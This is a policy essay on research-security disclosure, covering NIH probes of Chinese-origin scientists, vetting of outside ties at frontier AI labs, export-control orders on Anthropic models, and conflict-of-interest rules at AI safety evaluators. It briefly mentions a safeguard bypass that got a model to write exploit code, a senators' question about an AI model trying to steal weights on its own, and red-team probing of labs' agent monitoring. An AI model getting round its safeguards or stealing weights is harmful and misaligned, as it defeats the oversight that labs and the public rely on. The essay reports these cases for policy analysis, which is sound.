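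Nobody has published this comparison. The closest attempt is the GAO's January 2026 analysis of the NIH allegations. The number of investigations differed significantly by race, even after the auditors adjusted for citizenship and year. But once a case was open, race made no significant difference to whether the NIH found a serious violation, or to whether the scientist resigned or lost their job. The GAO concluded that the data did not indicate discrimination in the outcomes of NIH reviews.

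This is reassuring about what happened after an allegation. It can't show whether the allegations themselves were fair, because the data contain nobody who hid a foreign post and escaped notice. High violation rates can't show that either. If almost every driver on a road is speeding and a police officer stops only the Chinese ones, nearly every stop will reveal an offence, but the officer is still discriminating. Disclosure may have been somewhat similar, if the former investigator Michael Shannon is right that most US-funded researchers with international connections have left something out. The comparison is imperfect, because serious violations are presumably much rarer than omissions of any kind.

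A random audit, like the one that could measure leaks, would supply the missing group if it also recorded birthplace. The other four large funding agencies (the Defense and Energy departments, NASA and the NSF) are further behind than the NIH. They either don't collect demographic data or can't link it to their security reviews, and they told the GAO they had no plans to start using it. They cited a lack of staff and money, legal obstacles and worries about how researchers would react.

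Those worries are reasonable. A scientist who fears profiling may not want to tell a security office where they were born. An independent statistician could hold the information and publish only totals, so that the officials reviewing a case would never see it.

Congress has already ordered the agencies to run their security programmes in a way that does not "target, stigmatize, or discriminate" by race, ethnicity or national origin. None of the five had checked whether its safeguards achieved this, and the GAO recommended that all of them do so. NASA and the NIH agreed, the NSF said it would consider it, and the Defense Department did not comment. The Energy Department refused, saying it had designed its process to prevent discrimination. A good design is a reason to expect fair results, but the department cannot know whether the results are fair without checking them.

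### Screening by origin and screening by conduct

Some people might accept profiling if it caught more spies. A calculation with invented figures shows how many innocent people it could harm.

Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 researchers are of Chinese origin, and that 20 of the 10,000 are leaking protected knowledge through hidden ties. To favor profiling, assume that 12 of the 20 are of Chinese origin, a rate six times as high as among everyone else. An investigation identifies 75% of the people who are leaking and wrongly accuses 5% of those who are not.

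Under one policy, the authorities investigate all 2,000 researchers of Chinese origin. Under the other, they investigate anyone who has access to protected knowledge and a specific warning sign on their record, such as an undeclared foreign employer or unexplained copying of files. Suppose 300 people meet that description, including 16 of the 20 who are leaking.

| Invented example | Screen by origin | Screen by conduct and access |
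|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 2,000 | 300 |
| Leakers among them | 12 | 16 |
| Leakers identified | 9 | 12 |
| Innocent people accused | 99 | 14 |
| Share of accused who are innocent | 92% | 54% |

Screening by origin produces seven times as many false accusations and finds fewer leakers, and it never examines the eight leakers who are not of Chinese origin. The false accusations are mainly due to the size of the group, since 5% of 1,988 innocent people is 99, however carefully each investigator works. Even if all 20 leakers were of Chinese origin, the screen would identify 15 and still produce 99 false accusations.

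The result depends on the warning signs being informative. If careful leakers left few traces and only six of the 20 were among the 300, screening by conduct would identify four or five leakers, compared with nine for screening by origin. Someone who cared only about catching leakers might then prefer screening by origin, but it would still accuse about 11 innocent people for every leaker it found, compared with about three for screening by conduct. Better warning signs would be a fairer way to catch more leakers, and they would also help identify leakers of every other origin.

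Even under the better policy, more than half of the people accused are innocent, because leakers are rare. This is another reason to ask questions before dismissing anyone.

The NIH's actual reviews look much more like screening based on conduct. By June 2026, only 10 of the 273 reviews had ended without finding a violation, although 26 were still open. But the NIH counted violations of disclosure rules rather than leaks, so its figures can't be compared directly with those in the example.

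### The lawsuit over Jane Wu

Jane Ying Wu, a Chinese American neuroscientist who had worked at Northwestern University since 2005, was one of the scientists the NIH investigated over their ties to China. She died by suicide in July 2024. Her estate is suing the university, alleging that it discriminated against her and mistreated her.

A judge in Cook County, Illinois, allowed the suit to proceed in early 2026, Ogburn and Wu reported in the newsletter The Purple Wire. On July 16, Judge Jonathan Clark Green rejected most of Northwestern's motion to dismiss the case. Eight of the nine counts survived, including false imprisonment, medical malpractice and national-origin discrimination, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Judge Largely Denies Northwestern’s Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The forum, which supports the family, called the ruling a critical step toward accountability.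 In February, more than 1,000 academics had signed a letter asking Northwestern to apologise and change its procedures.

The ruling did not decide whether Northwestern discriminated against Wu. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would justify a claim, so the family still has to prove them. The case was due to move into discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, and a hearing on its progress was set for August 27.

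Discovery could allow, on a small scale, the comparison that the national data do not. If Northwestern investigated other professors over outside ties, its files might show whether it restricted their work in the same way, and whether those it treated more leniently had committed lesser breaches or differed only in national origin.

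## What carries over to frontier AI labs

Universities questioned their researchers about outside ties largely because federal funders had asked them to. A frontier lab normally pays its researchers from its own money, so no agency collects their disclosure forms, checks them against published papers or asks the lab to explain a researcher's honorary professorship in Shanghai. The lab has to decide for itself which outside posts to allow and how to check them. It has more power over its staff than a university does, and a leak from a lab could do far more harm than one from a university.

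### How a lab differs from a university

| | Research university | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Research results | Mostly meant for publication | Often trade secrets |
| Outside work | Usually allowed within limits | The contract can forbid it |
| Forms for funders | Senior researchers report posts and support | Normally none |
| Job security | Many professors have tenure | The employer can usually dismiss staff at will |
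| A serious leak | Unpublished data or designs | Model weights or working jailbreaks |

A university that banned outside work would lose many of its best computer scientists to companies. A lab can forbid outside work in the employment contract, as Google did for work related to its own business. But this power ends when the employee leaves, and California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. An engineer there who is forbidden to advise a rival can therefore usually quit and work for that rival instead.

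A lab can also decide for itself whom to ask about outside appointments. Federal disclosure rules don't cover most visitors, but a lab can question anyone with access to something dangerous, including a contractor who maintains the servers or a professor who comes in one day a week.

AI labs have very different kinds of secrets. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) describes the weights of a leading model as a file of probably several terabytes, which is hard but possible to smuggle out. Labs also have what Toner calls algorithmic secrets, which include training recipes, practical know-how and new research ideas. One of these may fit in a single sentence, and researchers often carry them in their heads when they change employers. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021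 to 2023.

A lab can limit how much data leaves its network, which helps protect model weights from both hackers and employees with second jobs. The limit doesn't protect knowledge that someone could explain in a short conversation, so that is the knowledge outside appointments put most at risk.

At-will employment makes it harder to ensure fair treatment. Tenure didn't guarantee a proper hearing for the scientists the NIH asked about, and most lab employees don't have tenure. A lab that finds an unfamiliar affiliation under an engineer's name could fire the engineer the same day without checking whether the affiliation is real.

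### What labs publish about outside work

Google's public code of conduct tells employees to avoid jobs, advisory posts and board seats with competitors or business partners if the tie could harm their judgment. It also tells them to inform their manager before joining any outside company's board. Because the code is mainly about conflicts of interest, a researcher could easily conclude that it doesn't cover an unpaid chair at Fudan University, which may be neither a competitor nor a partner. The stricter ban in Google's employment agreement became widely known only because prosecutors described it in the indictment of Linwei Ding.

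Labs publish much more about their models than about their employees' outside work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework describe dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the safeguards the companies plan against them. Readers can learn little from these frameworks about which second jobs a lab allows, or how it would discover one that an employee had hidden.

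Labs have good reason to keep private which employees their security teams watch and what triggers an alarm, because a thief could use that information. But publishing a rule that staff must report honorary posts would reveal nothing useful to a thief. Universities that share researchers with the lab would then know what it expects, and a professor could read the rule before signing two incompatible contracts.

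The case for publishing how many people can access a lab's model weights is less clear. The number could help outsiders judge the lab's security, but it could also help a spy choose a target. The lab could give the number to a government body or an auditor instead.

### Nine questions from two senators

On April 29, 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab to request some of this private information. They asked how each company vets and monitors people with privileged access, how many people can reach model weights and whether that number has changed. The standard letter appears in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

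The senators also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs, how many of them can access the weights, and which roles, if any, the company bars them from holding. They asked when a company would tell the government about a theft, including one that an AI model attempted on its own.

The most useful question is how many people in total can access a lab's model weights. A lab that doesn't know this can hardly protect the weights, and a fast-growing number would be a warning sign regardless of those people's nationalities.

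Counting Chinese nationals is much less informative. The letter cites a report that Chinese intelligence targets ethnic Chinese people abroad and that family or money in China makes someone easier to pressure. Both points apply equally to a naturalised American with parents in Nanjing, but the count would leave that person out. The letter also describes how Chinese programs pay researchers abroad to send knowledge home, yet none of the nine questions mentions second jobs. A company could have an accurate count of its Chinese nationals and still not know that an American on its safeguards team was paid to run a laboratory in Shanghai.

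The senators' release gave the deadline as May 26, while Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gave May 20. None of the nine companies appears to have published an answer. They may have replied in private, since Congress was holding classified briefings with leading AI companies at the time.

### Eighteen days in June

About six weeks after the letters, the Commerce Department ordered nationality-based restrictions on access to two models that Anthropic had released on June 9, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

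Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to cut off access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone within hours.

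The order drew objections at once. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its model as too dangerous to release widely. On June 23 a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

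A second letter, dated June 26, let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as reserving the right to change the terms. The letter left the restrictions on Fable in place, so Anthropic's foreign staff still needed a licence to use Fable, even though it was the version with more safeguards.

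Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests.

It is still unclear how serious the original problem was. Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play the problem down, although others could easily check that result. Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, defended the order before Congress, saying it was based on "our evaluation of the risks". According to S&P Global, he referred questions about the analysis to another part of the department.

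### What control by nationality misses

If Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from Americans, the order would have stopped a British hospital's security team from using Fable but still let American criminals use the Amazon technique. Commerce applied the licence requirement to foreigners from every country, even though it relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

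Checking nationality was mostly a problem with customers. A lab knows far more about its employees, because it has to verify their right to work and often sponsors their visas. A future order that covered only staff would be easy to obey, so it is more realistic than another worldwide shutdown. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a news report that the Trump administration had already considered barring foreign employees from frontier models before the June order, but left the idea out of an executive order because industry objected.

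Such an order would be very disruptive. CSET estimated that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* noted that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. Some of them probably worked on the safeguards that the government wanted the company to fix.

A nationality rule is also a poor way to identify people with outside ties. It would bar a Canadian engineer who has never worked for anyone else but let an American with a hidden job at a Beijing start-up keep full access. It would not have excluded Charles Lieber, the American chemist at Harvard who lied about his Chinese contract.

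The June 26 exemption took a more sensible approach by approving particular organisations and then trusting them with their own foreign staff. But nobody outside the government and the companies could see why some organisations were approved and others weren't. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that without a common standard, each lab may have to negotiate its own terms with the government.

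On August 3, five senators wrote to the administration to ask how it would avoid cutting off foreign employees who pose no security risk. They also asked whether the government would use export controls this way again, and requested a reply within 30 days (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

### When showing someone a screen is an export

The Commerce Department could apply export controls to employees in California because of the deemed export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is roughly anyone who isn't a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee, so the term covers a Canadian on a work visa but not an engineer born in Shanghai who has a green card. The home country is the one that most recently granted the person citizenship or permanent residence, so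 a Chinese-born scientist who became Canadian counts as Canadian.

The rule applies only when someone releases something that is subject to controls. Most university research is exempt because researchers intend to publish it. A lab that keeps its methods secret can't rely on that exemption.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone chat with a model probably does not release any technology, because the user sees only the answers, not the weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department took a similar view of cloud software in three opinions between 2009 and 2014. Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had that power in June.

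The law is clearer for staff who handle the weights directly. According to the Harvard essay, giving them access is probably a release. But in May 2025 the government abandoned the rule that would have put advanced model weights on the control list. Labs therefore have no general rule on which staff need a licence, and the government could again send its next instruction in a private letter.

A model that isn't subject to export controls can still produce information that is. Suppose a lab asks a foreign employee to test whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon. If the model's answer is good enough, it may fall under export rules, and the lab would have exported it by letting the employee read it. The lab can't know this in advance, because the test is meant to find out what the model will reveal.

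Companies that make aircraft and computer chips have long managed deemed exports with technology control plans, which set out who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. Under Commerce's guidance, a plan should have six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-checks. The Just Security article argues that every frontier lab with foreign staff near sensitive material should have such a plan.

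Other companies log who opened which file. AI labs would have to change this approach because a model creates new information on demand, so the article recommends that they log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. These logs would also help a lab investigate a suspicious outside appointment. If it learned that an employee had been working for a start-up since March, it could check what the employee had asked its models since then.

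### Vetting by contacts and access

Under arms-export Rule 126.18, nationality alone doesn't bar an employee from defence technology. The rule allows some transfers if the employer screens its staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. It also mentions salary or other continuing payment from such a country, which would cover many second posts.

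The State Department wrote this rule mainly for foreign companies that receive American defence technology and employ people of several nationalities. A US lab that borrowed the test would need to change it, because contact with Chinese nationals, taken literally, includes a weekly call to a parent in China. A lab that counted such calls would flag nearly everyone who grew up in China, and would in effect be screening by national origin.

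Contracts, payments and duties are better evidence of an outside obligation than family or friendship. An engineer who spends each summer at Fudan and supervises a student there has a continuing obligation to another institution, even without a salary. The lab can ask what the work involves and who directs it. It has no similar reason to ask about an engineer's calls home unless there are signs of pressure.

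How closely a lab looks should also depend on what the person can reach. The Just Security article proposes roughly three access tiers:

| What the employee can reach | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary company systems | Check of immigration status and government lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests for cyberattack and weapons abilities | Review of substantive contacts |
| Raw model weights, or the power to switch off safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, continuing checks and standards adapted from federal security clearances |

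This is much more proportionate than banning foreign staff. Most employees would answer few questions, and the lab could focus on the small number who could do the most damage.

The tiers work better for files and systems than for ideas. A new employee with no access to the weights may still sit in a weekly meeting where colleagues explain the latest training recipe. That employee could pass on Toner's one-sentence secrets as easily as someone in the top tier could. To make the tiers work, a lab would have to limit who attends such meetings and would lose some of the open discussion that makes research groups productive.

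The article is also mainly about foreign employees, because its subject is export law. A lab that asked only foreign employees about outside ties would repeat the mistake of the June order. An American who could copy the weights should answer the same questions as a French colleague with the same access.

Vetting can't remove the nationality rules altogether. If a Chinese national needs controlled technology, the lab has to apply for a licence for that person, submit a CV and keep the person away from the work until the government decides. Licence exceptions help nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers China. The government's policy is to refuse licences that would give Chinese nationals access to arms data. According to the article, labs can therefore be expected to keep some of them out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, however clean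 their records are. This is hard on those individuals, but they can still do most other work at a lab.

### Discrimination law

A lab that hires only Americans as a precaution may break the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act also forbids most employers to reject or dismiss citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. The citizenship rule has an exception for restrictions required by another law, a regulation or a government contract.

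Employers have often assumed that export rules require more than they do. The rules give no reason to turn away permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. The Justice Department has reached settlements with several companies that got this wrong:

- Clifford Chance, a law firm, agreed to pay $132,000 in 2018. It had kept non-citizens and dual citizens off a document review that involved arms-export data.
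- Honda Aircraft agreed to pay $44,626 in 2019 over job advertisements that limited applicants by citizenship status.
- General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in 2023. It had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents while checking its compliance with export rules.

Sums like these would matter little to a frontier lab. Damage to its recruitment could matter more, particularly if it had to tell its own researchers that it had unlawfully excluded people.

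The senators' question about roles closed to Chinese nationals is awkward for a lab to answer. Chinese nationals include green-card holders, so a lab that barred them all from a role without a law or contract requiring it could face a discrimination claim. But if the lab said it had no such roles, it might look careless to the senators. A lab could reasonably reply that it restricts roles based on the access they involve and a person's outside ties, provided it does so for everyone.

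Anthropic was in a different position because the Commerce Department ordered it in June to exclude foreign nationals. The company no longer had that justification once the government lifted the order.

### California's law on background reports

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities resist economic espionage. Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, said a technology company can't know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a program tied to China's military. He wants Congress to require foreign-influence checks at federal contractors and grant recipients, and to give technology companies federal authority to run the same checks on their staff.

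Lyons argues that California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act effectively prevents companies from running counterintelligence checks. The act requires an employer that buys an investigative report from an outside firm to tell the person being investigated in writing what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and let them ask for a copy. Lyons thinks nobody should show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject, so he wants federal law to override the California act.

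Part of this objection is sound. A spy who received the report would learn what the lab knew and perhaps how it had found out. But the act doesn't stop a lab from asking its employees directly about their other jobs. It also lifts the notice requirement when an employer orders a report because it suspects misconduct. Lyons's argument therefore applies mainly to routine checks on people who aren't under suspicion.

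Those people have the most to gain from seeing the report. Chinese names are especially easy to confuse in English because the usual spelling omits the characters and tones that distinguish them. An investigator might find a professor called Wei Zhang at a military university and wrongly attribute the post to an engineer of the same name in San Francisco. The engineer could quickly spot the mistake, but only if someone showed them the report.

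Toner also told the committee that state employment law may discourage the close vetting that labs need, and recommended that Congress consider removing such barriers. But Toner asked for "a scalpel", meaning a way to identify the few people who shouldn't have sensitive access, and warned against broad measures that would drive away foreign researchers. The Just Security article suggests a narrow federal override for certain sensitive AI roles, which would leave the California protections in place for everyone else.

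### Help from the government

The government may soon take over some of the checking. On June 5, a week before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, by October 3. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats and "assisting with personnel vetting". No agency or lab appears to have announced that the vetting help has begun.

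Labs could use the help because a company can search Chinese websites for an employee's name but can't easily tell whether a little-known institute is a front for the military. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The Just Security article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. This would also avoid part of the problem with California's law, since the lab would have no intelligence report to hand over.

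An employee whom the government had confused with someone else could lose access without a chance to correct the mistake. People who are refused a federal security clearance normally get written reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and a chance to reply. NSPM-11 offers lab staff nothing similar and, by its own terms, creates no enforceable rights. A lab could still refuse to act on a recommendation that came without reasons. It could ask the agency for an unclassified summary, show it to the employee and hear their reply before permanently removing access.

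## Disclosure at AI safety institutes and outside evaluators

Frontier labs also reveal some of their secrets to people they neither employ nor vet. Government safety institutes test models before release, and independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, check the labs' safety claims. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, only governments can test for national security dangers, because the work requires "access to very sensitive knowledge".

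A tester's tie to the lab being tested can bias the verdict. For example, a tester who owns shares in the lab could lose money if a bad result delayed a release. A tie to anyone else can expose what the lab revealed for the test. A tie to a rival lab creates both risks, since a tester who also advises OpenAI might judge Anthropic's model too harshly and might tell OpenAI what the test found.

Readers judging whether a tester is biased mainly need to know about the tester's ties to AI companies, but an institute trying to prevent leaks needs to know about every outside post, including an unpaid chair at a university with no stake in the result.

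### Ties that testers often have

- A secondment from a lab brings in someone who knows how the lab builds its models. But secondees expect to return, so they have a reason not to offend their employer, and they may go back knowing what the institute found at a rival.
- Former lab employees may still own shares, which can be hard to sell while a company is private. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, sold all of an OpenAI stake to avoid a real or perceived conflict, but had to wait for one of the company's occasional sales. OpenAI did not allow Barnes to donate the shares instead.
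- A professor with a part-time lab post may appear to an institute as an ordinary academic, because the professor's email address and publications show only the university.
- Lab funding includes research grants, fees for testing and free use of models. Anyone who hopes for more has a reason to keep the lab happy.
- An evaluator that works for several rival labs collects secrets from all of them. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and another three-week project did the same at OpenAI, according to METR. Both found new vulnerabilities.

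### Company ties among language researchers

Institutes need experts on language models, and many of those experts have ties to companies. Bosten and Kleinberg measured such ties in NLP using papers from the field's main conferences, workshops and journals since 2000. They searched the authors' affiliations for company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH", then counted the papers with at least one author from a company.

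More than a third of the papers from 2024 had an author with a company affiliation. Over the whole period, the share was 35% at EMNLP, a leading conference, and 18% at workshops. Company authors alone wrote 2.7% of all papers, and about a quarter of papers combined company and non-company affiliations.

These figures cover only the ties that authors printed in their papers. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the conferences, had no mandatory conflict-of-interest statement, so Bosten and Kleinberg had no set of declarations to count. They propose a short statement or checkbox when authors submit a paper. This would take almost no effort and could reveal shares and consulting work if the form asked about them.

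Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, came closer to measuring hidden ties. Because few authors report funding or employment in their papers, they looked up the CVs and websites of 681 authors from the ACL's 2022 conference. Of the faculty members with information online, 66% had received company funding (72% in the United States and 38% in Europe). Among student authors, 74% had held a company scholarship or internship.

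How many company ties researchers find also depends on which companies they look for. Abdalla and colleagues found a company affiliation on 14% of NLP papers from 2022, while Bosten and Kleinberg found one on 36%. Abdalla and colleagues searched only for the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange, which leaves out private companies such as OpenAI. A disclosure form with a fixed list of companies could have the same gap.

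Neither study shows that company ties distorted the research. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review that found nutrition studies fully funded by industry were seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as those with no industry money, but they have no such figure for AI. An institute that rejected everyone who had ever taken company money would rule out about two thirds of the faculty in Abdalla and colleagues' sample, including many of the people best able to test a model.

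### Public rules in Britain and the United States

The published rules differ most in how much the public can see:

| Body | What people declare | To whom | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | All paid outside work, plus other interests relevant to the job | Usually the line manager | The chair's interests and senior officials' paid outside posts |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No published rule of its own found | Not stated | No register found |
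| EU scientific panel | Any interest that could seem to affect independence | The European Commission | Every member's CV and declaration |
| METR | Conflicts that METR has not resolved | Readers of the assessment concerned | The policy and those conflicts |

The UK institute's most detailed public declaration covers Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who became chair of its forerunner in June 2023. He had invested in four companies directly within its scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his shares in the first three at a price based on their value when he took the job, so he could not profit from any later rise. He also arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability AI.

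Hogarth remained a partner at the investment firm Plural, but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. He also promised not to share non-public information with outside interests. That promise is much harder to verify than the sale of shares, because a conversation at Plural would leave no record. The public did not get the details until October 2024, 16 months after his appointment, when the department added his declaration to its *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024).

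The institute doesn't appear to have published its own rules for the people who run its tests. The UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service* covers the institute's civil servants, as well as people on secondment to the government. They have to declare their interests, and any relevant interests of close family and friends, before they start and whenever something changes.

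Staff must declare all paid outside work, even if it seems irrelevant. They have to declare an unpaid post only if it could bear on their job or bring someone else a financial advantage. A tester could therefore leave out an honorary chair at Fudan University because they honestly believed it had nothing to do with testing models. The line manager normally decides what to do about a declared interest. Most managers could decide what to do about shares in Anthropic, but they might need help from security staff to assess an unfamiliar institute in Shanghai.

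The government publishes the approved paid outside posts of senior civil servants, but a junior engineer may see more of an unreleased model than a director does. The institute could at least publish its rules for junior staff without naming anyone. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British research funder, already publishes its rules for secondees who keep a role at their home institution, which require them to declare their interests every year.

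CAISI, the American counterpart, is part of the Commerce Department. It says it recruits through federal hiring and guest researcher arrangements. General federal ethics law covers its employees, but a guest researcher may not be a federal employee, and no public rule specifies which outside posts a guest may keep. This gap matters more now that CAISI handles secrets from several competitors. In May 2026, it signed agreements to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

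The choice of CAISI's director shows why a published rule would help. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department dropped a plan that April to appoint Burns, a researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic. The department may have worried about bias, or it may have objected to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration at the time. With a public rule, outsiders could at least have seen whether Burns could satisfy it by selling any shares and staying out of tests of Anthropic's models.

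The department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, but he resigned after three months, Morris reported in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. If those reports are correct, outsiders can no longer look for bias by comparing CAISI's results with those of other testers, and have to rely on the little they know about the testers themselves.

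### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has the most open system. In June 2026 the European Commission announced a panel of 60 independent experts (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They advise its AI Office, which oversees the companies that make general-purpose AI models.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members, during their two-year terms, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members declare their interests, including relevant circumstances of close family, when they apply, and update the declaration when anything changes. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks these rules.

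The EU AI Act itself requires the declarations to be public. Anyone can download them, along with the members' biographies, from the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. A company that thinks a member is biased can check the member's declared interests before it complains.

The ban on contracts covers the expert but does not mention the expert's employer. One panel member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, an evaluator that charges labs for its work. The regulation doesn't clearly exclude someone in that position, but it requires members to declare anything that could reasonably seem to compromise their independence. The Commission also has to consider conflicts of interest when it assigns a task, so it could keep members off tasks involving their employer's clients. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a professor with a research grant from Google, because the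 grant agreement might count as a contract.

To limit leaks, the regulation restricts who sees a company's confidential information. When panel members need it for a task, the AI Office is supposed to give it only to the member leading the task and the contributors, normally three people in all. They must first explain how they will use and protect the information, and the AI Office can refuse if it foresees a security problem.

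The declarations are less useful against leaks because they concern independence. A member might reasonably think that an honorary chair at a foreign university has no effect on their judgment and leave it out. The published CV could reveal the chair only if the member had listed it.

### Evaluators that refuse lab money and evaluators that charge

METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments.

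Apollo Research asks labs to pay the market rate for evaluations, arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should develop like larger, established industries. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), its fee never depends on the result, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a lab stays out of that lab's evaluation.

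An evaluator paid a fixed fee earns nothing extra for a favourable verdict, but may still hope for another contract. METR avoids this problem, which makes it more independent, but it still depends on the labs for access. A lab that disliked one report could refuse to cooperate on the next, leaving METR with much less to assess.

In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes explains that METR also has to compete with the labs for staff. An evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic next year has a reason to evaluate Anthropic leniently now, and a list of current appointments wouldn't show that incentive.

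Readers can sometimes check for bias by comparing successive versions of an evaluator's review. METR (2026) used non-public material to review part of a risk report by Anthropic. It published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix describing the process and the differences between the two. Readers could therefore check whether METR had softened its conclusions, even though they could not see all the evidence.

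METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) details how the organisation keeps rival labs' secrets apart, including its six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's answers, and even among themselves they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff practise answering awkward questions, and they learn that a secret can get out through a meeting title on a room display or an admission that METR does not have access to a particular model.

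These measures protect a lab even if METR doesn't know about an employee's second job, because most employees never see the lab's material. They offer much less protection against someone on the evaluation team who also works for a rival. METR runs background checks when it hires people, but these would not catch a second job taken later.

An evaluator that holds several labs' secrets is also an attractive target for outsiders. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

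### China's network of institutions

China's counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), began work in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions, and the people involved have other jobs. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that by June 2025 it seemed to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. Its main task was to represent China in international discussions. It did not test models itself, though several of its members did.

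The network's members are very different. Tsinghua University is at its centre. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) works on AI safety evaluations but is on the US Entity List. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) belongs to the industry ministry and has an arm that serves the military industry.

The people involved often hold several posts. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs a separate AI safety institute in Beijing and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, leads two organisations at Tsinghua and helps convene meetings between Chinese and Western scientists on AI risks. These appointments are public, so foreign institutes can take them into account.

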